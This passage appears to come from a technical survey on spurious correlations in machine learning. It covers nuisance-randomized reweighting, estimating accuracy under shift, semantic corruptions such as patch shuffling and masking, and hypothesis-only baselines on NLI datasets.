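Only the X-ray model's accuracy differs enough between the majority group (about 77%) and the minority group (about 59%) to test the weights, and its estimate is exactly right. If the border had indicated the wrong hospital collection in a fifth of the images, the estimate would have been about 74%, so the border is probably a good indicator of the collection. Ordinary models would provide a better test, since reweighting their held-out data should give about 50%, 78.5% and 63% on the three tasks, but the paper doesn't report these scores.

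The test scores are further evidence that the weights broke much of the correlation. After the reversal, reweighting-NuRD beat ordinary training by 65 points on Colored-MNIST, 17 on Waterbirds and 24 on the X-rays. The training penalty also uses the nuisance, though, so the weights don't account for the whole gain. Widening the border on Waterbirds made little difference to accuracy, which was 81%. Raising the penalty strength from 1 to 5 made training unstable. Some runs ended near 50%, and the others averaged 76%.

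When Puli and colleagues removed the correlation from both the training and test data and gave NuRD a constant in place of the nuisance, it scored 88%, against 89% for ordinary training. The method therefore loses little accuracy when there is no correlation to correct. With the correlation present, held-out accuracy fell by 6 points on Waterbirds and 14 on the X-rays.

### Why generated samples fail

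The generative version of NuRD trains a model to produce an input from a label and a nuisance. It then draws labels and nuisances independently and generates an input for each pair. If the generator reproduced $p(x \mid y, z)$ exactly, the new data would follow the nuisance-randomized distribution without reweighting.

The method works when the input is just two numbers. On the task with Gaussian features, both versions scored 71% on held-out data and 58% on the test set, with 66% on the reweighted data and 67% on the generated data. The midpoint rule doesn't apply here because the nuisance is continuous and its averages are what change. (With the stronger penalty, reweighting-NuRD reached 61% on this test set, leaving out the unstable runs.)

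On images, the generated data give misleading scores. The 80% accuracy on Colored-MNIST would be impossible if the data were correctly randomized, because colour would no longer predict the label and shape matches it only 75% of the time. The generator was given the label, so it may have left traces of it that real images lack. A classifier can learn such traces and score as well on held-out generated images as on those it was trained on. On the X-rays, a model that scored 90% on generated images scored 41% on the test set, which is worse than guessing.

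Puli and colleagues suggest two causes. Generated images may depend too little on the nuisance once the label is fixed, so a classifier never has to learn to ignore it. The images may also be too low in quality for what a classifier learns from them to transfer to real images. The X-ray generator combined a real border with a newly generated lung region, but this did not prevent the failure. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on generated images did no better than chance on real ones, perhaps because the generator had only about 3,000 training images.

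Like held-out training data, held-out generated data share the peculiarities of the data the classifier was trained on. Reweighting avoids this problem by using real images, so it is the safer way to measure accuracy even when it leaves a small effective sample.

### A randomized score is not a reversed score

A model that depends on the nuisance is less accurate when the nuisance is misleading than when it is uninformative, so nuisance-randomized accuracy overstates the model's accuracy after a reversal. For the ordinary X-ray model, the difference is about 26 points.

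With a binary nuisance that behaves symmetrically, the straight line gives the reversed accuracy from the randomized and held-out accuracies:

$$\text{acc}(0.1) = 2\,\text{acc}(0.5) - \text{acc}(0.9).$$

For the X-ray model trained by reweighting, the formula gives $2 \times 68 - 75 = 61\%$, which matches the measured value. For the Waterbirds model it gives 77%, 6 points below the measured 83%, because the formula doubles any error in the randomized estimate.

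More generally, one can weight each held-out sample by $p_{te}(z \mid y)/p_{tr}(z \mid y)$ to estimate accuracy on any member of the nuisance-varying family. This requires knowing how the nuisance depends on the label in the new setting. The training data contain no information about that dependence, but unlabelled inputs from the new setting sometimes do.

### Recovering the agreement rate from unlabelled inputs

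A person looking through the reversed Waterbirds test set would notice many seabirds in front of forests, even without labels. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a procedure in *Beyond Invariance*. They assume that $p(x \mid y, z)$ stays the same, as in the nuisance-varying family, but they let the frequency of every combination of label and nuisance change, including the label frequencies. Their method needs training data with recorded nuisance values.

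They first train a classifier to predict the pair $m = (y, z)$, for example "waterbird on land". They calibrate its probabilities on labelled held-out data. They then estimate the new frequency $\pi_m$ of each pair by expectation-maximization (EM), a method that alternates between two steps. Starting from the training frequencies, the first step computes how likely each pair is for each unlabelled test input $x_n$, given the current estimates:

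$$q_n(m) = \frac{\pi_m\; p_{tr}(m \mid x_n)/p_{tr}(m)}{\sum_{m'} \pi_{m'}\; p_{tr}(m' \mid x_n)/p_{tr}(m')}.$$

Dividing by $p_{tr}(m)$ removes the influence of the training frequencies. The second step sets each $\pi_m$ to the average of $q_n(m)$ over the test inputs, and the two steps repeat until the values stop changing. If the inputs contain enough information to distinguish the pairs, there is a single best solution.

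Suppose there are only two categories, matched and mismatched, a detector identifies each correctly 80% of the time, and the agreement rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The detector will label 26% of the test images matched, because it mislabels some of the many mismatched ones. Using that share directly as the estimate would give an agreement rate of 0.26. EM starts at 0.90 and moves to 0.77, 0.57, 0.41 and 0.30 in its first four rounds. With enough images, it converges to 0.10, the only rate at which this detector would label 26% of them matched.

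Sun and colleagues use the estimated frequencies to adjust a classifier's predictions. One can also use these frequencies to estimate the accuracy of an unadjusted model, by giving each held-out sample the weight $\pi_m/p_{tr}(m)$.

The evidence that the procedure finds good frequencies is indirect, because it comes from the quality of the adjusted predictions. Sun and colleagues trained models on data with a strong correlation between the label and the nuisance, then tested them on 21 distributions ranging from perfect correlation in one direction to perfect correlation in the other. The tasks were a version of Colored-MNIST and detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, where the nuisance was the patient's sex. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. As the correlation reversed, ordinary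 models got steadily worse, while models trained not to rely on the nuisance stayed level. The adjusted models matched the latter where the nuisance was uninformative and beat them elsewhere, because a model adjusted for the reversal can still use the reversed correlation.

Sun and colleagues estimated the frequencies from batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled inputs. On Colored-MNIST, larger batches brought the results closer to those of a model given the true frequencies. On the official Waterbirds test set, the adjustment reached 95.2% average accuracy, compared with 93.2% for ordinary training. On CivilComments, it reached 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training. The largest group in CivilComments was even more common in the test data than in the training data, which favours ordinary training.

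The procedure assumes that inputs with the same label and nuisance value are distributed the same way in the training and test data. *VX-One* (2026), which describes a system for security triage, reports a case where this assumption failed. Its test data included port scanning, a kind of network attack absent from the training data. Several estimators, including a version of EM that tracks only the label, estimated the label frequency at 4% or less, when the true value was 55.5%. Treating port scanning as a nuisance value wouldn't have helped, because the training data contained no examples of it.

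### User-written slices

Sun and colleagues' method needs a record of the nuisance for training. In *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), the user instead writes short rules, such as "the review contains the word *not*" or "the image is blurry". Each rule divides the data into slices. Mandoline compares how common each combination of slices is in the labelled held-out data and the unlabelled test data, then weights each held-out sample by the ratio of test frequency to held-out frequency. If blurry images are 30 times as common in the test data, each blurry held-out image gets 30 times its original weight. The method can also account for rules that the user knows to be unreliable.

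This works well when the rules capture the change. In one experiment, 1% of the held-out photographs and 30% of the test photographs were blurry, and a model classified about 97.5% of the sharp ones and 91% of the blurry ones correctly. Mandoline's estimate of test accuracy was off by 0.16 points on average, while unadjusted held-out accuracy was off by 1.74. On CivilComments, where the held-out and test sets differed in how often comments mentioned particular demographic groups, Mandoline reduced the error from 1.62 points to 0.12. A standard method that doesn't use slices had an error of only 0.03 points there. It trains a classifier to tell held-out inputs from test inputs and converts the classifier's probabilities into weights.

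A reversed correlation is harder to handle because the frequency of the nuisance may not change. In the running example, half the images show water before and after the reversal, and only the pairing of backgrounds with birds changes. Reweighting by a water-background slice would therefore give every image a weight of 1, and the estimate for the ordinary Waterbirds model would stay at 91% when the true accuracy is 66%.

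The estimate improves if the slice also depends on the model's prediction. One such slice contains the images where the predicted bird matches the background. From the group accuracies calculated earlier, this is about 88% of images before the reversal and 43% after it, so the change is detectable in the unlabelled data. Reweighting lowers the estimate to 72%, which is still 6 points too high. Mandoline assumes that the model's accuracy stays the same within each slice, but it falls from 96% to 22% where prediction and background match and rises from 54% to 99% where they don't. These two errors partly cancel, so the estimate is this close partly by luck.

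According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods that estimate performance without new labels commonly assume that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same when the distribution of inputs changes. Full Waterbirds images satisfy this assumption because the bird determines the label, but a few coarse slices violate it because they leave out most of what distinguishes one bird from another. On Colored-MNIST, even the full images violate it.

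Chen and colleagues account for such gaps in an error bound. One part of the bound measures relevant changes that the slices miss, and more data does not reduce it. Another part grows with the largest weight and shrinks as the number of labelled samples increases.

Their experiment with HANS, a set of sentence pairs whose hypotheses use only words from the premise, shows how large the first part is. In SNLI, an older dataset, only 1.7% of pairs with this kind of overlap are not entailments, so overlap is a strong cue for entailment there. In HANS, half are not entailments. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the SNLI held-out data so that it contained some HANS examples to reweight. With a single slice for word overlap, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding three more kinds of slice, based on likely non-entailments, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty, lowered the error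 to 5.9 points. Adding another from a classifier that separates the two datasets lowered it to 0.6. A user without test labels would have seen five different estimates and had no direct way to tell which was most accurate.

### Confidence and agreement

Some estimators need no knowledge of the nuisance and use only the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that most of these methods adjust a parameter until average confidence matches accuracy on labelled held-out data, then apply the same adjustment to the test data. For example, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) picks a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out samples above it equals held-out accuracy, then predicts test accuracy as the share of test samples above that threshold.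 Difference of Confidences (DoC) instead uses the change in average confidence between the two sets.

These methods fail for a calibrated model that uses only the background. In the running example, that model has a confidence of 0.9 on every image. Reversing the correlation doesn't change this, so the predicted accuracy stays at 90% while the real accuracy falls to 10%. Comparing several models doesn't help if they all use only the background, because they will agree and make the same mistakes.

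Li and colleagues calibrate each class separately and combine several confidence scores. They report that this lowers the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. They focus on changes in how data are acquired, such as a different scanner. Calibrating each class separately can't correct for a nuisance, since waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water get the same adjustment.

In *ODP-Bench* (2025), Yu, Li and colleagues tested ten estimators on 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset they measured the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy across many models, where 1 means a perfect ranking and $-1$ a perfectly reversed one. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, they used 30 models each and took the worst group as the test set. This table compares four of the estimators on these datasets and on the new ImageNet test set from the first section, whose images are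 slightly harder:

| Estimator | New ImageNet test set | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| DoC | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.37 | −0.75 |
| Agreement between models | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.53 |
| Confidence Optimal Transport | 0.36 | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.79 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to overconfidence. Ordinary CelebA models, for instance, tend to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. For comparison, Yu and colleagues ranked models separately within each category of PACS, a dataset of pictures in different styles whose categories have no strong spurious correlation. The estimators did much better there. This supports the overconfidence explanation, but PACS differs from the other three datasets in many ways besides the missing correlation.

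The test sets also differ from the held-out data in their label frequencies, because a group defined by its label and nuisance contains only one label. This probably explains the strongly negative scores of Confidence Optimal Transport, which compares the labels a model predicts on the test data with the label frequencies in the held-out data. If the worst group is waterbirds on land and the held-out data consist mostly of landbirds, a perfect model predicts "waterbird" every time, and the method gives it a low accuracy estimate. A model that wrongly predicts "landbird" gets a higher estimate. A test set with a reversed correlation and unchanged label frequencies would not have this problem, so the scores overstate how badly the method would do within the nuisance-varying family.

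Rank correlations also don't show whether an estimate is close to the true accuracy. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) provides a more direct measurement by testing classifiers on unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three datasets and by 7 to 13 on a fourth, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16. An estimator that relied on the fall in confidence would have missed much of the loss. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which recalibration can't repair because it changes the values of the scores but not their order. New subtypes are a different kind of shift from a reversed correlation, but a model that relies on a nuisance should be even less likely to lose confidence, since each background is as familiar as before.

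### What unlabelled data leave open

Better estimators can't remove the need to know which feature is the nuisance. In the two-feature example from the theory section, the training data don't identify it. If the nuisance reverses, so that it agrees with the label 10% of the time instead of 90%, the two features match in 18% of the test inputs instead of 82%. This makes the shift easy to detect without labels, but the test inputs have the same distribution whichever feature reversed.

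A model that uses the first feature as its prediction is therefore 90% accurate in one case and 10% accurate in the other, although the labelled training data and unlabelled test data are identical. Any estimator that uses only these data gives the same estimate in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of them. The methods of Puli and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues avoid this problem because a person specifies the nuisance. If the nuisance is unknown, labelling just ten test samples would nearly always be enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 10%.

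## Making nuisance-only inputs and checking what they still contain

The reweighting method needs a nuisance-only version of every held-out example, which is hard to make if nobody has recorded the nuisance. But people often know what the semantic feature is and can destroy it instead. If the label is still predictable afterwards, the remaining evidence must come from a nuisance. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues call an operation that destroys the semantic feature a *semantic corruption*.

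Write $x^*$ for the semantic features and $T(x, \delta)$ for the corrupted input, where $\delta$ is any randomness in the operation, such as the order in which it shuffles pieces of an image. $T$ is a semantic corruption if, for every member of the nuisance-varying family,

$$T(x, \delta) \perp x^* \mid z.$$

Once the background $z$ is known, the corrupted image carries no further information about the bird. The definition conditions on $z$ because, in the training data, a picture of empty water is evidence of a waterbird. If background and label are independent, the definition implies that no model can predict the label from corrupted images better than chance, so we can test a corruption by checking whether a model does.

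Replacing an image with random noise also satisfies the definition, but the result is useless because the noise also removes the nuisance, which here is the background.

### Shuffling, masking and filtering

*Patch shuffling* cuts an image into squares and rearranges them at random. A bird's wing shape depends on how neighbouring squares fit together, whereas a square of water looks like water wherever it ends up. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with an input of three numbers and a label from 1 to 3:

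$$y = 1: (-z, z, z), \qquad y = 2: (z, -z, z), \qquad y = 3: (z, z, -z).$$

The label is the position of the reversed sign. Shuffling the numbers destroys that position, but their sum is still $z$.

Shuffling words does the same to a sentence. "Jon speaks but Bob does not" entails "Jon speaks", but rearranging its words can produce "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which contradicts "Jon speaks". Puli and colleagues shuffle groups of one to four words.

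*Masking* blacks out the region that contains the semantic feature, such as the centre of a chest X-ray, where the heart is. For sentence pairs, the equivalent is hiding the premise. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) discusses an even simpler option, keeping only a 20-by-20-pixel square from the top left corner. This fails if the object fills the picture.

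*Filtering* works when the semantic feature has a distinctive scale or brightness. The heart appears on an X-ray as a large, bright, fairly uniform area, so removing the low spatial frequencies (the slow changes in brightness across the image) should remove most of it. An intensity filter instead blacks out every pixel brighter than a threshold.

| Corruption | Removes | Keeps | Unsuitable when |
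|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling patches | Shapes and layout | Colour and texture within each patch | One patch can show a telling part, such as a beak, or the nuisance depends on layout |
| Masking the centre | Everything in the centre | The border | The object extends past the mask, or the nuisance is in the centre |
| Removing low frequencies | Large, smooth shapes | Fine detail | Object and nuisance have similar frequencies |
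| Removing bright pixels | Bright objects | Dark areas | The nuisance is bright too |
| Shuffling word groups | Word order | Vocabulary, including words the two sentences share | Single words give away the meaning |
| Hiding the premise | The relation between the sentences | The hypothesis | The nuisance involves both sentences |

### Checking the patches with two accuracies

Puli and colleagues tested patch shuffling on versions of Waterbirds in which background and bird type are independent. They trained and tested a model at each patch size, on images 224 pixels wide:

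| Patch width in pixels | Number of patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1 | 86% |
| 112 | 4 | 76% |
| 56 | 16 | 73% |
| 28 | 64 | 64% |
| 14 | 256 | 58% |
| 7 | 1,024 | 57% |

The background can't help here, so any accuracy above 50% comes from what is left of the bird. With 14-pixel patches, that is little.

On the original data, where background and bird usually match, models given patches smaller than 28 pixels were at least 85% accurate. What remains of the bird supports only about 58% accuracy, so the models must rely mostly on the background.

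Both numbers matter because a good nuisance-only input should score low when the nuisance is uninformative and high when it is informative. Random noise would score 50% on the independent data, which looks better than 58%, but it contains no background. Whole images contain the entire bird, yet they would score about 90% on the original data.

The second score also indicates how much information about the background remains in the patches. Suppose the background matches the bird in 90% of the images, as in the paper's NuRD experiments, and a model can identify the background from the patches with probability $q$. If the model predicts the bird type from the background alone, its accuracy is $0.9q + 0.1(1 - q)$. An accuracy of 85% then requires $q$ to be about 94%, so little of that information has been lost.

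A stronger model might score above 58% in this check by finding more of the bird in the same patches. Building the independent data also requires knowing each image's background, which semantic corruptions are meant to make unnecessary. The result is good evidence for small patches on Waterbirds, but someone with a new dataset and no record of the nuisance can't repeat the check.

### How errors in the corruption affect the reweighted data

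With a recorded nuisance, the weight that breaks the correlation is $p(y)/p_{tr}(y \mid z)$. With a corrupted input it becomes $p(y)/p_{tr}(y \mid T)$, where $T$ is short for $T(x, \delta)$. Call the resulting distribution $p_T$. Proposition 1 of the paper limits how far it can be from the nuisance-randomized distribution:

$$\lVert p_\perp(y, x) - p_T(y, x) \rVert_1 \le m\,\epsilon,$$

$$\epsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_\perp\big[\,\lvert p_{tr}(y \mid T) - p_{tr}(y \mid z)\rvert^2\,\big], \qquad m^2 \ge \mathbb{E}_\perp\big[\,p_{tr}(y \mid T)^{-2}\,\big].$$

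The left-hand side sums the differences in probability over all label-image pairs. The quantity $\epsilon$ is the typical distance between the label probabilities given the corrupted input and those given the true nuisance. The factor $m$ is large when the corrupted input sometimes makes the label look very unlikely. Any classifier's accuracy under $p_T$ is within $m\epsilon/2$ of its nuisance-randomized accuracy.

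The proof compares the two weights for one example:

$$\frac{p(y)}{p_{tr}(y \mid z)} - \frac{p(y)}{p_{tr}(y \mid T)} = \frac{p(y)}{p_{tr}(y \mid z)} \cdot \frac{p_{tr}(y \mid T) - p_{tr}(y \mid z)}{p_{tr}(y \mid T)}.$$

The first factor on the right converts an average over the training distribution into an average over the nuisance-randomized distribution $p_\perp$. The distance is therefore at most the average size of the second factor under $p_\perp$, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds in terms of $m$ and $\epsilon$.

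The error $\epsilon$ is zero if $T$ is a semantic corruption, which makes $p_{tr}(y \mid T, z)$ equal to $p_{tr}(y \mid z)$, and if $T$ also keeps everything in the nuisance that helps predict the label, which makes $p_{tr}(y \mid T, z)$ equal to $p_{tr}(y \mid T)$. The score on independent data tests the first condition, and the score on the original data tests the second.

The bound can be loose. In an example from the previous section, the border of an image shows the wrong background 5% of the time and is related to the bird only through the true background. In that example, $\epsilon$ is about 0.17 and $m$ is about 5.1, so the bound on the distance is 0.89, but the actual distance is 0.32. For accuracy, the bound allows an error of 45 percentage points, but the estimate for the ordinary Waterbirds model was only 4.5 points too high. The proposition is more useful for identifying what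 can go wrong than for putting an error bar on an estimate, especially because nobody can calculate $\epsilon$ without knowing the nuisance.

### Results in NuRD

Puli and colleagues then used corrupted images in place of the recorded nuisance in the reweighting version of NuRD. They ran it on Waterbirds and on X-rays labelled for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. As in the earlier pneumonia experiment, the X-rays come from two collections, and the nuisance is the collection. (They dropped pneumonia because models detect it poorly even when the nuisance is known.) In both tasks the nuisance agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. They chose the patch size, mask width or filter setting on validation data weighted to make nuisance and label independent. The test accuracies are averages over ten training runs:

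| Source of the weights | Waterbirds | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded nuisance | 87.2% | 81.7% |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Masked centre | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Bright pixels removed | 86.9% | 71.0% |
| Added random noise | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Random crops | 73.7% | 59.9% |
| None (ordinary training) | 68.0% | 65.3% |

On Waterbirds, three of the corruptions work as well as recording every background, since a gap of 0.3 points is well within the standard errors of 1 point or more. On the X-rays, the best corruption does 3 points worse than the recorded nuisance. That gap is probably real because both standard errors are 0.3 points, but masking still achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement.

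Random noise and random crops, which were not designed to remove the semantic feature, serve as comparisons. Noise does surprisingly well on Waterbirds, and Puli and colleagues suggest that this is because the background fills much more of the image than the bird does. A model can average out the noise over hundreds of patches of water but has far fewer patches of the bird to average over, so noise can act as a rough semantic corruption.

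The improvement depends on removing the bird. When Puli and colleagues computed the weights from a model trained on whole images, NuRD's accuracy on Waterbirds stayed below 70%. Such a model can recognize many birds on unusual backgrounds and give their labels a high probability, so these images get low weights when they should get high ones. The images it gets wrong receive the most weight, and it gets some of them wrong because the bird is hard to recognize. Reweighting then changes the label's relationship to the bird as well as to the background.

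Accuracy on the X-rays similarly fell when the mask left part of the heart visible. Masks wider than about 154 pixels cover the heart. Accuracy was 78.7% with a 196-pixel mask and 78.3% with a 168-pixel one, but 77.2% at 140 pixels and 73.6% at 112. On Waterbirds, mask width made almost no difference, and even the 112-pixel mask, which covers a quarter of the image, gave 86.3%.

Patch size had a less regular effect. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 82.5% with 28-pixel patches and 84.9% with 56-pixel patches, although the larger patches keep more of the bird. The standard errors are up to 2 points, so this difference may be due to chance.

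Corruptions also help *Just Train Twice*, which first trains an ordinary model and then gives extra weight to the examples that model gets wrong. The method assumes that the nuisance caused those mistakes. When Puli and colleagues trained the first model on shuffled patches instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 86.5% to 89.0%. When they weakened the correlation so that the background matched the bird only 75% of the time, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 84.6%. The larger gain makes sense because an ordinary model relies less on a weaker nuisance, so the background causes fewer of its mistakes. Both versions needed validation data with group labels, so they still used some knowledge of the nuisance.

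### Where the corruptions fail

Intensity filtering works on Waterbirds but does poorly on X-rays. Its best accuracy on X-rays is 71.0%, only slightly above the result for random noise. Raising the threshold, which leaves more of the image intact, lowered accuracy to 68.0%, 62.0% and 57.1%, the last of which is well below the accuracy of ordinary training. A likely reason is that brightness depends on the nuisance as well as the heart. Some scanners, for example, show the air in the lungs as white. Removing bright pixels may therefore remove evidence of the scanner, and a milder filter may also leave the heart visible.

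Patch shuffling is unsuitable when the nuisance depends on position. Puli and colleagues describe a dataset with a handwritten digit in the middle of the image, surrounded by coloured squares. In training, the digit usually determines the colour of each square, in a pattern that depends on the square's position. Shuffling the squares would destroy this pattern, so the researchers masked the middle instead. NuRD then reached 71.1% accuracy on test data with random colours, compared with 51.7% for ordinary training. The digit predicts the label only 75% of the time, so 71.1% is close to the maximum.

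Natural photographs can have the same problem. If dogs often appear beside cows, the dog is a nuisance, but shuffling small patches destroys the dog's shape along with the cow's. A model trained on the patches would miss this nuisance, and reweighting would leave the correlation between dogs and cows in place.

Hiding the premise fails when the nuisance is a relation between the two sentences. HANS tests whether a model relies on word overlap, which can't be measured from the hypothesis alone. Puli and colleagues compared ways of corrupting the input by training models with debiased focal loss, which gives less weight to examples a nuisance-only model already gets right. Accuracy on HANS was 63.6% with ordinary training and 69.3% when debiased focal loss used the known nuisances. Shuffling groups of three words gave 68.4%, but hiding the premise gave only 65.2%.

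The difference mostly disappears when the nuisance is a negation word in the hypothesis, which hiding the premise leaves intact. In that case, worst-group accuracy with *Just Train Twice* was 72.1% for hidden premises and 71.9% to 74.3% for shuffled words, depending on the size of the word groups being shuffled.

Choosing a corruption therefore requires some idea of where the nuisance might be, even if nobody has labelled it. Puli and colleagues suggest choosing by validation accuracy, but in the HANS experiments this meant using 1,000 examples from the HANS training set. In those examples, as in the test set, word overlap doesn't predict the label.

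### Cutting out the object and filling the hole

The ideal semantic corruption would remove the bird and leave the rest of the image untouched. Puli and colleagues considered this unrealistic for most tasks because someone might have to outline the object in every image. Software can now do much of that work. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to find the object from its name and an inpainting model to fill the gap. Processing all of ImageNet took just under 30 hours on a single multi-GPU machine.

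Filling the gap matters because a black hole in the shape of a duck still gives away the duck. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this leak for a different purpose, which is testing methods that rank pixels by importance. Let $M$ be the mask that marks the removed pixels and $T$ the image after removal. The mutual information $I(T; y)$, which measures how much $T$ reduces uncertainty about the label, satisfies

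$$I(T; y) = I(y; T \mid M) + I(y; M) - I(y; M \mid T).$$

The first term on the right is the information about the label in the remaining pixels, and the second is the information about the label in the mask. The third is what the mask would add to the edited image. If the removed pixels are filled with a reserved colour, the mask can be recovered from the edited image, so the third term is zero and the image contains all the mask's information about the label. If the mask is the same central square in every image, the second term is zero because the square's outline gives no information about the label.

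In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the leak in models that identify individual jaguars from photographs, where the coat pattern is the semantic feature. They divided each model's retrieval score on backgrounds alone by its score on cut-out jaguars. With the jaguar blacked out of the background images, the ratio averaged 0.50 over 102 models. With generated vegetation in its place, the average fell to 0.40, and one wildlife model's ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The number of models that did at least as well on backgrounds as on jaguars fell from 12 to 3.

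The two methods ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so a black hole in the image mainly exaggerates how much models can get from the background. But these tests used existing models on edited images, so the scores may also reflect how unusual the images are.

The same problem occurs in ordinary object classification. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that blacking out objects with distinctive outlines, such as sunglasses and obelisks, lowers accuracy much less than masking them with a method that hides the outline better.

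Inpainting models can invent objects in the gap or let the mask's shape influence what they draw, according to *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025). They could therefore fill a bird-shaped gap with another bird, which would defeat the purpose of removing the original. The paper's remedy is to enlarge the masks during training or replace them with rectangles. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) warns that generating a whole new background can also introduce unwanted foreground objects.

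A model's accuracy on inpainted images alone can't show whether the removal worked. *Corner Cases* (2025) enlarged the masks slightly before filling them, to avoid traces at the edges, and found that the ImageNet backgrounds still helped a model predict the label. Parts of the object may have remained, but the same result would also be expected if the object was gone and the background was a nuisance. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data in which background and label are independent, as in the patch-size check.

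Some methods check directly for anything left of the removed object. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) accepts a mask only if two models largely agree on it, then searches the filled image for animals and rejects the image if it finds one, whether left over or newly generated. Waterbirds images don't need these steps because the birds were pasted onto complete photographs, so the original backgrounds are available.

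Nauen and colleagues use a classifier-based filter instead. They try up to three masks for each image and use six classifiers to measure how strongly the filled background suggests the original class. Their scoring rule favours masks that leave little evidence of that class. This suits their aim of pasting objects onto neutral backgrounds for training, but it is less suitable for measuring a nuisance, because a classifier may associate "cow" with a pasture as well as with a leftover ear. Selecting backgrounds this way could remove part of the nuisance and make nuisance-only accuracy too low, which would make the bound on minority-group error from the theory section too optimistic.

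## Nuisance-only tests of language, image and medical datasets

Researchers deliberately built Waterbirds with misleading backgrounds. Larger datasets collected for general use may also contain nuisances, even though nobody put them there on purpose. To find out, researchers have removed the part of the input that the task depends on and trained a model on the rest.

### Sentence pairs without the premise

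For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption, which serves as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). Each label describes how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should give almost no information about the label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, whose premises come from a wider range of texts, it scored 53.9%, and guessing the most common label scored 35.4%. The best model in the paper that was given both premise and hypothesis scored 86.5% on SNLI and 77.0%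 on MultiNLI.

The cues come from the crowd workers' habits. A quick way to contradict a caption is to add "not" or "nobody", or to write that somebody is sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity. Mentions of cats are also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the captions describe dogs. For entailed hypotheses, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral ones, they added a reason or purpose that the caption didn't mention, which made the hypotheses longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example of an entailed hypothesis contained "animals" and "outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the 67% comes from many different habits.

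The experiments in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* cover ten datasets with a neural network in place of the word counter:

| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Commonest label | Hypothesis only | Best full-input result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
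| FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.5% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | none given |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

On SPR, which was generated automatically from another dataset, the hypothesis-only network beat the best published full-input result. On the last four datasets, the network gave every example the most common label. Those four are also the smallest, so the network may have had too few examples to learn a cue that was there, and its scores are only weak evidence that the datasets contain no such cues.

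Stronger language models have raised the hypothesis-only score on SNLI just slightly. Feng and colleagues reached 70.1% with BERT. The score on MultiNLI rose more, to 61.7% with a version of T5 that Elazar and colleagues trained, so an old hypothesis-only result can understate how much signal a dataset contains.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only accuracy is also high when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on these data did much better on the output of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that text from different language models shares patterns that differ from those in people's writing.

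*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again finds "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" among the strongest cues for contradiction in SNLI. Product-of-experts training gives less weight to examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. Removing it lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points, so held-out accuracy is nearly useless for judging whether the method reduced the full model's reliance on the hypothesis.

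### Questions without the image

In visual question answering, a model sees a photograph and answers a question about it. Many questions have a likely answer whatever the photograph shows, such as "2" for "How many…?" or "tennis" for "What sport…?". To weaken this link, VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. This lowered the accuracy of a question-only model from 48.2% on the previous version to 43.0%.

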